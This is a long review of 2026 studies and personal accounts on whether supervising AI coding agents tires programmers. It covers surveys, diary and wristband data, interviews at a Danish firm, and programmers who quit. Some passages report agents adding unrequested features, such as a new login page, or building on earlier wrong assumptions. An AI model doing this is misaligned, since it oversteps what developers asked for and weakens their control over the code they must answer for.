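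There is good research on short breaks, but it concerns other kinds of work. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis in PLOS ONE, combined 22 groups of students and employees, totaling 2,335 people. Some took breaks of up to ten minutes, while the comparison groups kept working or took a different kind of break.

Each effect size is given as *d*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. An effect of 0.35 on fatigue means that about 64% of people who took the break were less tired than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 50% if the break had no effect.

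| Effect of short breaks | Groups | *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vigour | 9 | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.55 |
| Less fatigue | 9 | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| Better performance, all tasks | 15 | 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.37 |
| Better performance after clerical tasks | 2 | 0.56 | 0.01 to 1.12 |
| Better performance after creative tasks | 3 | 0.38 | 0.11 to 0.64 |
| Better performance after cognitive tasks | 9 | −0.09 | −0.39 to 0.20 |

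Short breaks made people feel somewhat better but showed no sign of improving performance after demanding mental tasks, the kind closest to code review. Longer breaks helped performance more, and Albulescu and colleagues suggest that recovering from highly draining work may take more than ten minutes.

Even the result for fatigue may not apply to programmers. Eight of the nine groups did clerical or emotionally demanding work, such as office tasks, nursing or answering calls, and only one did a purely cognitive task. Participants rated their own tiredness and usually knew they had just had a break. Albulescu and colleagues judged only four of the 22 studies to have a low risk of bias. Still, a ten-minute break is short enough for a programmer to try easily.

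What she does in the break matters. According to one theory the meta-analysis draws on, people recover when they face none of the demands their work made on them. By that standard, neither checking a second agent while the first one runs nor planning the next feature on paper is a break.

Thinking on paper could also limit *cognitive debt*, an idea of Margaret Storey's that O'Reilly describes. This debt builds up when agents keep adding to a program and its developers lose track of the design, so later changes become harder to make and check. A programmer who has sketched the structure herself can give the agent clearer instructions and notice sooner when it goes wrong. An hour on paper delays the next task but may save some of that time in review. This is plausible, though no trial seems to have tested it on people who use agents.

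Longer absences reduce output much more. Someone as exhausted as The Thinking Builder probably needs a month off regardless of the lost output, but that doesn't answer Holz's request for something people could do every day.

### Better tools for handling agents

xjdr's remedy is the only one of the three that researchers seem to have tried on programmers using agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes a tool for people who run several coding sessions at once. Its designers first studied 14 developers who regularly work this way and found that they struggled both to coordinate their agents and to monitor them. Developers who then used the tool reported that they could plan better, knew more about what was going on and found it easier to pick up a task after an interruption. They also said they could comfortably supervise more sessions. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they were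 less tired at the end of a day.

Such a tool should help most with recalling where a task stood, which is also difficult for coding agents. In *Switch-SWE* (2026), all seven agents tested finished fewer tasks, at higher cost, when users switched them between unfinished ones. An add-on that picked out the relevant history and summarised the state of the task raised completion by 5.5 to 15.5 percentage points. Agents don't get tired, so their trouble came from losing track of information. If programmers struggle partly for the same reason, a good on-screen summary should help them too.

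marvinh.dev also expects better tools to help and regards the overload as a sign of a transition, in which programmers can generate code at scale but don't yet have the means to manage it. The essay asks for editors that understand a programmer's intentions, so that one command could reorganise data across a whole project.

The danger is that programmers will use any attention they save to run more agents. Mergify's *how agents work with parallel agents* describes how its writer used to manage only two, mainly because finding the right session was hard. Once that became easy, the limit disappeared, and the writer now opens a session for nearly every task, including small chores that had waited for months. A human still has to review every resulting pull request. In the example day, a tool that removed all the recall time would save an hour for the programmer with four agents. She could go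 home earlier, or start more tasks and be as busy as before.

Choosing new tools also takes effort, and the fatigue of keeping up with AI is separate from that of supervising agents. In October the software consultancy thoughtbot published research on engineering, product and technology leaders at American healthcare companies. *What causes AI fatigue for engineers and how to ease the strain* (Newman, 2026) reports that 73% of these leaders felt significant or moderate pressure to evaluate every new AI trend, and that 59% struggled to evaluate AI technologies consistently.

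thoughtbot advises teams to ask executives what they hope to gain from a new tool, since the team may already be working towards it another way. It is fine to admit to not knowing a tool, and enough to follow the general trend and pick a promising one to try later. For a tool they do consider, teams can reuse the checks they already apply to other suppliers, such as how it handles their data and whether it is likely to last. This costs little output, because most of the tools they ignore would never have helped them. thoughtbot sells its services to healthcare companies and hasn't shown that teams who follow the advice end up less tired. But a programmer who took up xjdr's suggestion by trying every new agent manager would soon see the sense in it.

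## July to November 2026: studies of developers working with AI

The advice Holz received depends on what makes the work tiring, and most people who gave it were relying on their own experience. Between July and November 2026, researchers published several studies in which programmers rated how demanding they found working with AI. When programmers judged their work as a whole, most said AI made it lighter, but when they rated one task at a time, they reported a higher mental load on the tasks they did with AI. Both findings can be true of the same person, and neither shows whether she is more tired after a month of working with AI.

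### Who answered the survey of agent users

The survey by Wu and colleagues comes closest to the situation of Holz's friends, because all 203 respondents were using coding agents. The researchers recruited them over five weeks in August and September 2026, first through LinkedIn posts and referrals and then through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Respondents could receive $6 for the 20-to-30-minute questionnaire.

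Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and discarded almost two thirds of them, some evidently from people who wanted the money without doing the work. They rejected 251 because people had finished too quickly, and also removed duplicates, bots and people who failed attention checks. One discarded answer began "A strong survey response would be:" and had probably been pasted from a chatbot. Such strict screening may have excluded a few honest people who read fast. But the main results pointed the same way for both the 124 people recruited through LinkedIn and referrals and the 79 from Prolific.

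The typical respondent had used agents for a year. Half used them daily, and about three quarters used at least three different agent products. Nearly two thirds lived in the United States, and a third were freelance or independent developers. Half said they used agents partly because they hoped development would feel less mentally demanding.

### A lighter workload and demanding supervision

Respondents generally thought they had got what they hoped for, and large majorities reported a lighter workload and less mental effort. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

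The tasks that most respondents found very demanding were reviewing unfamiliar code, tracking changes and judging whether the output was right. Fewer said this of monitoring agents while doing something else, or of dealing with approval requests and other interruptions, which are closer to what people usually mean by context switching. That counts a little against switching as the main cause of the trouble, although keeping track of several agents' changes involves switching too.

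The 63% figure does not prove that agents have made programming harder, because supervision can be hard work and still be less work than what it replaced. Respondents compared their workload with what it would be without agents, but they rated the supervision activities without comparing them to anything. Reviewing a colleague's code or writing a difficult piece of code by hand might have scored just as high.

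The questions were also about demand, not tiredness. Wu and colleagues wrote them for this survey instead of using an established fatigue scale, so the results describe something close to cognitive load. Holz's complaint comes up directly only in a written comment from one respondent, who said the shift from writing code to mostly reviewing it "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week".

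### What a correlation of 0.34 means

Wu and colleagues also reported that respondents who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks tended to agree more strongly that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work (correlation 0.34). These respondents were also more likely to say that other people's productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working (correlation 0.37).

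The researchers get such a figure by ranking all respondents on each of the two answers and comparing the orders. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose 200 people answer, and we take the 100 who find monitoring most demanding. If monitoring were unrelated to satisfaction, about 50 of them would be in the less satisfied half of the 200. With a correlation of 0.34, about 61 would be. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation, 0.20 to 0.47, corresponds to between 57 and 66 people. The link is probably real but loose, since about 39 of the 100 would still be in the more satisfied half.

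A correlation also can't show which came first. The strain of supervising may make people unhappy with their work, but people who already dislike their work may find supervising more of a strain, and a chaotic codebase or an impatient manager could cause both. Wu and colleagues call the results exploratory and make no causal claim.

Another possible explanation, that some people agree with every statement in a questionnaire, is less likely here. Wu and colleagues compared 22 difficulties (ten supervision activities and twelve common agent problems) with statements about people's work. After a correction for running so many tests, 73 of the 88 comparisons with lower satisfaction, self-doubt, worry about jobs and pressure to keep up were statistically significant, compared with only five of the 88 with enjoyment and a sense of ownership. If people were agreeing out of habit, the difficulties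 should have been linked to the pleasant statements as well.

About a quarter of respondents agreed both that agents made coding more enjoyable and that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work. This shows that one person can hold both a good and a bad opinion of the same tools, though it is not quite what Holz described.

All the respondents were volunteers who still used agents. The survey excluded anyone who had stopped because the work was too exhausting, so it may understate how tiring supervision is. But people with a complaint may have been more willing to spend half an hour on a questionnaire.

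### What programmers leave unchecked

Developers can make supervision less demanding by reviewing code less thoroughly. In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This was somewhat more common among people who found it hard to monitor agents alongside other work (a correlation of 0.24) or to handle interruptions (0.22).

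Approving such code may save effort but cause worry later, since 46% were concerned about having to answer for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. Participants in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) also said they worked harder to check AI output because they were accountable for it.

Also, almost two thirds of programmers (64%) often approved at least one kind of agent request without looking closely, such as running a risky command or reading a file that contains passwords. The share was 61% among people who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67% among everyone else, a difference that could be chance. It was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, and 43% among those who didn't. That gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often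 and how long each person had used agents, though perhaps heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

Some of this is sensible, because programmers don't need to study repeated requests to run the same tests. But a low rating for mental load may mean either that the agent was easy to work with or that the programmer had stopped checking. Differences in checking alone could leave two people with the same tools in very different states at the end of the day. Wu and colleagues found that the freedom programmers gave their agents depended much more on the programmer than on the kind of work. Differences between people explained 28% of the variation, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%. The other 70% was unexplained.

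### Three demands of supervising an agent

In September, *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) described how developers supervise agents, based on direct observation. Unlike a questionnaire, observation can show how the activities people find hard fit together during a task. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers over video for about 90 minutes each. Each developer worked for up to 40 minutes on a task from a real project, using their normal agents and thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervise.

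The researchers started from Thomas Sheridan's account of how people control autopilots and industrial robots, in which a supervisor plans, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. Coding agents changed this sequence. Planning and instructing became one step, because an agent can work directly from a plan in ordinary language. Waiting and reviewing the finished work each became a separate stage. While waiting, some developers planned another task for another agent. One said he might do other work or "just watch YouTube".

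Park and colleagues then read 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, with nearly 13,000 comments in all. The threads were in forums for experienced developers and for users of Claude Code and Codex. The researchers found three demands that recur throughout a task.

One is keeping the agent to what the developer intended. In the earlier password reset example, the agent might also add a new login page. The developer tries to prevent this in the plan, watches for it while the agent runs, and checks for it again at the end. Correcting the agent doesn't always help, because over a long session it may build on its earlier wrong assumptions.

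Developers also have to enforce standards that working code can fail to meet. The reset link may work even though the same logic is repeated in four places in the code behind it. One developer complained of "lazy, sloppy, repetitive, and overly defensive code" even with good tests. Tests can show that the link expires after an hour, but a person usually has to judge whether colleagues will be able to change the code next year.

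The last demand is to keep understanding a program that an agent is writing. Some developers read the code as the agent produces it or discuss it with the model, and some still write the hardest parts themselves. One occasionally rewrote a risky function without the agent "just to keep the map in my head".

Better models should ease the first two demands, since an agent that follows instructions and writes tidy code needs less correction. It is less clear that they will help with understanding, because a more reliable agent can add code faster, and the developer has written none of it. This may be why reviewing unfamiliar code ranked first in the survey by Wu and colleagues, even though their respondents were using agents in the summer of 2026.

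### Moving the effort elsewhere

The Reddit developers coped by putting more effort into planning, having other agents do some of the checking, and turning repeated corrections into written rules or automatic tests. One reported that after careful planning, agents could run "for days without interruption" and return clean code.

Each method saves some effort and moves some elsewhere. Planning puts the hardest thinking at the start of the job. Someone has to set up the reviewing agents, decide when to end their exchanges, and keep the rules up to date. The saving is probably worthwhile for weekly work but doubtful for a one-off task. For small changes, some developers gave up on the agent. One found it "mentally much less taxing to just code it up manually" than to keep asking for the same correction.

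Park and colleagues did not measure how tiring any of this was or whether the coping methods worked. Forty minutes is too short to see someone wear out. The developers had also seen Sheridan's stages before they drew their own diagrams. For the Reddit analysis, an AI model first picked out the threads with the most passages about supervision, so those threads come from people with a lot to say about it. In the first 30 threads, a third of the 1,114 relevant passages were about review and only 40 were about fixing code by hand. These counts reflect how often people discuss a task, which may not match how much effort it takes.

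### Four days at SAP

Neither of those studies compared work with AI to work without it. *Beyond Productivity* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues, 2026) did, using 21 developers at two Californian offices of the business software company SAP. Over four days, the developers kept a paper diary of their ordinary work. For each task, they noted its start and end times, whether they used generative AI, and how much mental load they felt on a scale of one to seven. They also wore a wristband that recorded signals from the body.

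A diary like this is better than a general questionnaire because the developers rated particular tasks instead of summing up months of experience, and the same people rated tasks with and without AI. But the ratings date from the spring of 2025, before agents did most of the work for many programmers. The results mostly concern chat tools and code suggestions, and can't show what it is like to supervise four agents.

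Tasks with AI received ratings about one point higher. To get this figure, the researchers fitted a model that predicts each rating from several things at once:

load rating = the person's usual level + AI use + type of task + 0.007 × length in minutes

The first term allows for people who rate everything highly. Development tasks scored 0.6 points above collaboration tasks and 1.4 above those in the third category, "other". With all of that accounted for, using AI added 0.996 points, as much as making a task about 2 hours and 20 minutes longer (0.996 / 0.007 = 142 minutes).

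One point is probably too high an estimate for programming. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, an earlier paper from the same project published in July, shows that "other" tasks included lunch, walks and socialising. If those entries stayed in the later analysis, some of the difference comes from comparing AI-assisted work with breaks. For development tasks alone, the July paper reports an average load of 4.72 with AI and 4.14 without, a gap of 0.58, though this comparison doesn't adjust for task length.

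The developers may also have used AI when a task was hard. In the July paper, the researchers call this unlikely because the developers said they used AI mainly for monotonous work, but even a monotonous coding task could be harder than the documentation someone wrote unaided. The researchers had also encouraged everyone to use AI for at least an hour each day, so some may have used it where they normally wouldn't, which could easily have made the work more awkward.

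### Helpful tools and mental load

The developers found AI helpful in 88% of the development tasks where they used it. They felt more productive in those tasks (4.00 on a six-point scale, against 3.27 when it didn't help), but the load was almost the same, at 4.70 when AI helped and 4.88 when it didn't. The July paper concludes that the extra load comes from dealing with the AI, whatever the quality of the result. That may be right, but only about a dozen tasks were in the unhelpful group, too few to rule out a sizeable difference in load.

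*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (November 2026), a laboratory-style study of how people understand code, reached a similar result. It reports that AI help increased people's workload with both short and long pieces of code, and at every level of experience. It attributes the increase to readers having to manage the AI and compare its output with their own understanding, while still having to understand the code. The extra workload stayed about the same however hard the code was, whereas it should have varied with difficulty if AI made the code itself easier to understand.

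This could explain why the SAP developers reported a higher load but not significantly higher productivity. They rated how productive they felt in development tasks at 3.93 with AI and 3.72 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What the body signals added

The wristband measured pulse, sweating, skin temperature and movement. In laboratories, heart rate and sweating can distinguish hard mental tasks from easy ones. At SAP, Brandebusemeyer and colleagues tested whether any of eleven measures helped predict a load rating once the model included AI use, type of task and length.

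Only skin temperature was linked to how demanding developers found a task, varying slightly less during tasks they rated as more demanding. Adding it to the model explained 1.4% more of the variation in ratings, and the link was no longer statistically significant when the researchers grouped the ratings into low, medium and high. A steady skin temperature may just mean that someone sat still. The researchers detected no improvement in the model from adding heart rate or sweating.

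The load the developers reported may have been real despite these results. Outside a laboratory, a flight of stairs or an irritating email can also change a person's pulse, and the study was too small to find weak effects. The researchers tested whether the signals matched the ratings, not whether using AI changed the signals. For now, a programmer's own report is better evidence of mental load than wristband data, and a manager could not use a wristband to find out who is overloaded.

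### The same developers, asked in three ways

On the first and last days of the project, the SAP developers also did short set exercises, such as finding a bug or writing tests, some with GitHub Copilot and some without, and filled in a standard workload questionnaire after each one. When they used only Copilot's suggestions or only its chat window, they finished sooner and reported less workload than without Copilot. When they used both in one exercise, they were no better off than without it.

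Together with a general question from the start of the study, this gives three different answers from practically the same people:

| What the developers judged | Answer |
|---|---|
| Whether AI reduces mental effort at work in general | 3.59 out of 5, between neutral and agreement |
| A short set exercise | Less workload with one way of using Copilot, no less with two |
| An everyday development task | Load of 4.72 out of 7 with AI, 4.14 without |

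The exercises were small and self-contained, so one good suggestion could nearly finish the job and was easy to check. At work, the developers had to fit the AI's code into a large program with its own history. They may also have moved between tools more often. One developer said afterwards that a lot of cognitive load came from the "management of several windows, tools, and tasks at once".

The July paper recommends that developers decide before starting whether to use the tool's suggestions, for small code changes, or its chat, for debugging or questions about a wider part of the program. This takes little effort to try, but the developers in the study chose for themselves when to mix the two, and they may have switched because the exercise was going badly. In that case, sticking to one would not have helped.

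### Six months with coding assistants

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, by Annie Vella and Kelly Blincoe of the University of Auckland, is the best evidence that programmers think AI reduces their cognitive load. Its two surveys, whose findings on flow are in the previous section, took place in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 people answered both. The engineers rated how an assistant affected "the mental effort required to complete your development tasks", from 1 (much worse) through 3 (about the same) to 5 (much better).

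Among those who answered twice, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 3.60 over six months. Individual ratings fell for 29% of them and rose for 19%, but the overall change could be due to chance. A lower rating can also still be positive. An engineer who moved from "much better" to "somewhat better" counts as a decline, though she still thinks the assistant makes her work easier.

By the second survey, 82% of engineers said they spent less time writing code, but on average they reported only slightly more time on code review. Vella and Blincoe suspect that people don't count all their checking. An engineer who glances over a suggestion, rejects it and rewords the request is reviewing code, but it may feel to her like part of writing. If so, programmers will tend to underestimate how much of their day they spend on supervision.

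The favourable ratings should be discounted somewhat. Vella and Blincoe surveyed only people who were using assistants, and 40% of the original group didn't take part in the second survey. Those who had become disillusioned may have been the least likely to answer again. The average number of tools each engineer used also rose from 1.9 to 2.9, so the slight decline may have more to do with using several tools than with growing tired of any one of them. Like the SAP data, these results are from before agents were common.

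### One task, one day and several weeks

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues think memory explains part of the disagreement. People summing up months of work give extra weight to recent or striking events. A dreaded chore that AI did in ten minutes is easier to remember than thirty ordinary tasks that each took a bit more concentration.

But the answers could differ even if everyone's memory were perfect, because they describe different quantities. A rating for one task seems to measure how hard the work felt while it lasted rather than the total effort. In the SAP data, a 100-minute task scored only about a third of a point higher than a 50-minute one, although it presumably took far more effort in total. People who say AI reduces their workload may well be thinking of the total.

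The SAP averages for development tasks show how the two can move in opposite directions. This example uses invented times of 50 minutes for a task done by hand and 40 minutes with AI. Multiplying the load rating by the hours worked gives a crude measure of total effort.

| Illustrative day | Without AI | With AI, same tasks | With AI, same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 6 | 6 | 7.5 |
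| Hours worked | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Load rating | 4.14 | 4.72 | 4.72 |
| Load × hours | 20.7 | 18.9 | 23.6 |

If the programmer does the same six tasks, each hour is harder but her day takes 9% less effort, and she can accurately say that AI has lightened her workload. If she fills the hour she saved with more tasks, her day takes 14% more effort. Her rating for each task is the same in both cases. With these ratings, AI saves effort only if it cuts the time for a task by more than about 12%.

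Fatigue over weeks depends on how well she recovers, which neither the ratings nor the table includes. If a night's rest makes up for 25 units of effort, she starts every morning fresh, even on the longer list of tasks. If it makes up for only 21, she carries over 2.6 units from each day and by Friday evening has built up 13, more than half of an ordinary day's effort. She might clear that over a quiet weekend, but not if she spends it working with her agents.

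None of these researchers followed tiredness for that long. The SAP diary lasted four days, Vella and Blincoe asked about mental effort twice in six months, and Wu and colleagues asked respondents to think about a single month. The earlier "brain fry" survey did ask about mental fatigue, but only once. A diary like SAP's could fill the gap if people who run agents kept it for two months and also rated their tiredness each morning. If the morning ratings rose from week to week, people would not be getting enough rest to recover from the work.

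## August to November 2026: working hours, employers' demands and people who stopped

Many programmers faced new demands from their employers at about the time they started using agents. Managers expected features sooner, some companies began grading how their staff used AI, and news of layoffs made people worry about their jobs. These pressures could exhaust someone who has never supervised an agent, so programmers who blame the tools for their exhaustion may be tired from workplace pressure instead. Studies and personal accounts from these months suggest that employers do make the exhaustion worse, but some of the most exhausted programmers have no employer.

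### An AI programme at a Danish company

*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, by Adam Alami, Elda Paja and Abhishek Tiwari, is a study of a Danish software company with 1,200 employees, which they call SoftHouse. Its products support public health services and tax administration, where mistakes can have legal or safety consequences. SoftHouse began introducing AI in January 2025. It dropped GitHub Copilot after three months because engineers were unhappy with the code it produced, and switched to Claude Code and Claude Desktop. About a year into the programme, the researchers interviewed 21 employees for an average of 50 minutes each. Twelve of them later commented on the findings.

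SoftHouse didn't require its employees to use AI, but made clear that it wanted them to. It created a scale from level 1, for novices, to level 5, for people who work through agents, and asked employees to rate themselves. A lead engineer said management wanted people at level 4. A test manager called the measuring "very offensive and uncomfortable" and thought her colleagues used AI partly because they feared being fired.

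The researchers describe five psychological costs:

| Cost | What people described | Software engineers (10) | Everyone else (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty distress | Not knowing which skills and habits will stay useful | 10 | 6 |
| Accountability anxiety | Answering for work they can't fully vouch for | 10 | 3 |
| Craft identity disruption | No longer feeling like someone who makes software | 10 | 1 |
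| Loss of meaning and satisfaction | Less pride and enjoyment | 10 | 2 |
| Heavier cognitive load | Working harder to check and justify AI output | 7 | 1 |

Heavier cognitive load is the closest of these to what Holz's friends described, and it was the least common among the engineers. But the counts are rough. To illustrate uncertainty distress, the researchers quote an architect who uses some of his free time to keep up with new models, yet they count no architects as having it.

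Alami, Paja and Tiwari think that AI itself causes these burdens and that the way a company introduces it makes them worse. That would make the workplace a secondary cause, but its effects are hard to separate from AI's. One engineer said the work would go much faster if they weren't responsible for the code. An agent wrote that code, but somebody has to read all of it because of SoftHouse's obligations, whereas a hobbyist could run the same program and stop once they saw that it worked.

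Everyone in the study worked at SoftHouse, so the study can't show how they would feel using the same tools without a scale to move up. The director of the AI programme recruited the participants, knew who they were and took part herself, which may have made some people careful about what they said.

### Technostress in 26 countries

Researchers call the strain of using and adapting to technology *technostress*. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues analysed written answers from 121 software professionals. They recruited 102 through Prolific and most of the others at one South American software company. About three quarters used AI at work every day, though the researchers don't distinguish assistants from agents.

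They first asked for an experience in which using or adapting to AI had made work harder or more stressful. Some people gave answers of more than one kind:

- 63 described software that was harder to understand, control or maintain.
- 59 described extra work.
- 29 described the strain of adapting to AI or working within its limits.
- 10 described changes in expectations, responsibilities or relations with colleagues.
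- 13 had no such experience, or said AI made their work easier.

This is weaker support for blaming the tools than it looks, because a question about using AI invites complaints about AI. The people who described extra work also had different reasons for it. Some had to correct faulty code, while one had bosses who "think I can finish everything much faster" and gave them more work and less time to do it.

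When the researchers asked about careers instead, 55 people worried about whether software jobs would last, 25 mentioned new pressure from employers, and 29 saw AI as more of an opportunity than a threat. The answers depend so much on the question that the counts can't show which cause matters more.

A few people did describe exhaustion. One often found reviewing and debugging AI code "more mentally exhausting than writing it from scratch", which supports blaming the tools. Another had taken over data science work after layoffs, so the added workload could explain that person's exhaustion. De Souza Santos and colleagues also asked participants to rate their emotional exhaustion and several sources of stress, and plan to analyse the ratings later. The results could show whether the most exhausted people are those who find the tools difficult or those whose workload has grown.

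Studies of technostress often find that technology intrudes on people's personal time, but that theme didn't emerge here. This is surprising, given the late nights described in the essays from early 2026. Perhaps most professionals don't run agents late at night, or perhaps they didn't mention it because none of the three questions was about evenings.

### Twelve-hour days

On 20 September, an anonymous engineer using the name voxium posted an angry complaint about his employer on X. According to TechSpot's *Engineer says Claude Code has made his job "soul-sucking"* (2026), Claude produced everything in his new job, from product specifications to tests and reports. "People are working 12 to 13 hours a day just to press enter," he wrote.

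He mostly blamed management for putting staff under so much pressure to ship that they had little time to check or understand the code. He said he wouldn't mind the arrangement if they had more time. He told Business Insider that managers often judged success by counting pull requests and features, even when the features did little for users. But he also wrote that nobody was thinking any more and that there was "no sense of victory", and more time might not fix those problems. In NDTV's *'Demotivated' Techie Says AI Use Taking Away Ability To Reason*, an employee says their company discourages code review to save time. Skipping review removes one of the most demanding parts of supervision, yet the employee still felt directionless and had stopped learning.

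Nobody can check voxium's account, because he did not name himself or his company. Several programmers replied that their workplaces were similar, but contented people had little reason to answer, as with Holz's post.

If the hours are right, they could explain most of the tiredness at his company. Multiplying the SAP developers' load ratings from the previous section by hours worked gives a rough comparison. Eight hours of development work come to 33 units without AI (4.14 × 8) and 38 with it (4.72 × 8), an increase of 14%. Working 12.5 hours without AI comes to 52 units, an increase of 56% over eight hours without it. Agents would have to be far more taxing than the tools at SAP for supervising them to add as much load as the extra four and a half hours.

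There is little good data on how common such days are. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that out-of-hours commits (code submitted outside a person's normal schedule) rose by 19.6% in the Multitudes report. Lauren Peate, who runs Multitudes, says its interviews suggest that pressure to get more done contributed to the rise.

But the same developers merged 27.2% more pull requests. If their total commits rose by the same percentage, the share made outside working hours fell by about 6% (1.196 / 1.272 = 0.94). The developers may have been submitting more code at every hour rather than working longer, but this is only a guess, because commits and pull requests are different units. The figures also date from late 2025, when fewer people used agents.

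### Loneliness, boredom and lost understanding

Kasra Kyanzadeh joined the team behind Codex at OpenAI in June 2026 and left software two months later to make films, though he had no complaint about his employer. He had spent more than a decade at young companies, including Airtable and Watershed, and liked solving problems with other people. According to The News International's *OpenAI engineer quite coding for filmmaking* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider interview, he found that one engineer with a few agents could now build a whole feature alone, and that programming had become lonely.

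He also disliked the rhythm. An agent took a few minutes to finish a task, too little time for him to become absorbed in anything, so he juggled five or six tasks or looked at Twitter. Code review took up more and more of his day. These complaints are about working with agents, so easier targets probably wouldn't have kept him.

In *I'm done using AI* (2026), Brett Codes, a lead engineer who has programmed for 20 years, describes giving up the tools in August after more than a year of serious use. Management had returned from a conference with a mandate to use AI or be left behind. By mid-2026, Claude Code could build a sizeable project without Brett editing a line. "I barely had to think," Brett writes. Finishing so many tasks could feel exhilarating, but Brett became a reviewer and tester of the agent's work, stopped learning, stopped caring about the software and grew depressed. Brett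 also objects to AI's effects on society and the environment.

Employer pressure prompted the complaint, but the complaint itself is about lost craft and the boredom of barely having to think, rather than exhaustion from making too many decisions.

Others returned to writing code by hand because they no longer understood their own work. A senior engineer in Silicon Valley told Newport in January that Claude Code had probably cut a week-long task to two days. He later wrote that features he had built with it had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss would fire him if it happened again. He knew he should review the code carefully, but found it easy to skip the review when everyone was trying to work ten times as fast. He now writes most of his code himself and uses AI for narrow or annoying jobs.

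One of Newport's commenters did review carefully, spending several days on a bug fix by Claude Fable. The fix passed colleagues' strict review, but the commenter, who is also going back to coding by hand, could barely explain it to a manager the following week. Research by Anthropic, described in Scientific American, provides some experimental support for this complaint. Among engineers working with an unfamiliar software library, those who used AI weren't significantly faster than those who didn't, and scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library afterwards.

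None of these people made tiredness their main complaint, so their accounts are weak evidence that agents are exhausting. They are better evidence that "AI has ruined my job" can mean several things, which need different remedies. Time to check code might satisfy voxium, and working in pairs might have helped Kyanzadeh, but neither would let Brett go back to writing code himself. The accounts also can't show how common such feelings are, because programmers who quit are more likely to be written about than those who carry on contentedly.

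### Programmers who enjoy it more

The developer Obie Fernandez, whom Willison (2025) quoted that December, thinks people react differently to agents depending on what they value in programming. He expects agents to seem irrelevant to people who mainly enjoy writing code, but to give people who care about the decisions more room for them. He now feels that typing code himself is a waste of time.

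This fits some of SoftHouse's staff. A test engineer, whose job was already to check software, liked having AI find gaps in her tests. But the same person can react in both ways. A SoftHouse architect was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" for building prototypes, but complained that AI was taking the fun parts and making him a "prompt monkey". Fortune's *AI is boosting productivity* (2026) quotes Andrew Duca, founder of the tax software company Awaken Tax, who had "never found coding more fun" but was "kinda depressed" that a skill he had spent thousands of hours learning was becoming a commodity.

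A commenter on Newport's essay who mostly builds new projects doesn't understand the complaints of boredom, and reports having "a lot of fun" and being busier than ever. New projects don't have the old, tangled code that another reader's agent couldn't handle.

Newport also surveyed more than 300 developers the previous winter and says most had moved from writing code to instructing agents. He doesn't say how he found them, what he asked or how many gave each answer, so the survey can't show whether enjoyment or disappointment is more common. The developers' opinions may have changed since then, as the Silicon Valley engineer's did.

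### Seniority and country

In *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, published in November, Srinivasa Desikan (2026) argued that AI's effect on engineers depends on their place in the labour market. He thinks it mostly benefits senior people in richer countries. Agents can most easily take over the work of junior developers, maintainers and offshore engineers in cities such as Bangalore, which built its place in the world economy on demand for cheap code. He asks who still understands the code and takes up Yegge's question of who keeps the hours that AI saves.

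Srinivasa Desikan's essay draws on two years of engineers' writing, patterns in more than four million Hacker News and Reddit posts and comments, and conversations with friends and former colleagues in the industry. He contrasts Simon Willison, who chooses his own projects and hours, with a junior engineer in San Francisco who had become "basically a proxy to Claude Code", passing on his manager's instructions. The engineer grieved that anyone could now do what he had taken years to learn, and feared that the next model would make his job unnecessary. When discussing understanding, Desikan cites a team of Margaret-Anne Storey's students who, seven or eight weeks into a project, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something.

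Srinivasa Desikan acknowledges that Hacker News, the source of his four million posts, leans towards founders and senior engineers, so the people he worries about most are probably underrepresented. His opening contrast between Willison and a junior engineer also doesn't show that junior engineers are more exhausted. Willison is worn out by late morning despite his freedom, while the junior engineer describes grief and insecurity. Senior engineers could be the group that AI tires most, even if they also benefit most from it.

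At SoftHouse, a person's role seemed to matter more than seniority. All ten engineers, from a junior with two years' experience to a lead with thirty, reported four of the five costs, though only one of them was a junior. The technostress survey could test this better because 75 of its 121 respondents had five years' experience or less, and they lived in countries including Kenya, Brazil and Germany, but de Souza Santos and colleagues have so far reported everyone's answers together.

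### People who set their own hours

Founders and hobbyists have no manager to set their targets, which makes them useful for comparing the two explanations:

| Situation | If supervising agents is what tires people | If employers' demands are what tires people |
|---|---|---|
| A founder or hobbyist takes up agents | As tired after each hour as an employee | Hardly more tired than before |
| An employee's targets rise and she works longer | More tired by evening, but no more after each hour | More tired |
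| An employee keeps her agents and gets easier targets | Still tired after each hour of supervision | Recovers |
| An employee gives up agents and keeps her targets | Recovers | As tired as before, or more |

Employers' demands don't easily explain Willison's mornings or the sleep Armin Ronacher lost over tools he was building for himself. But people without managers can still be under pressure, because founders have customers and competitors. Stannard, who runs his own business, describes how a joke about "escaping the permanent underclass" turned into a compulsion to get as much done as possible, all the time. The pressure he put on himself came from a fear of falling behind, much like the fear at SoftHouse. He now sits in a comfortable chair away from his computer with a notebook and lets his agents stay idle.

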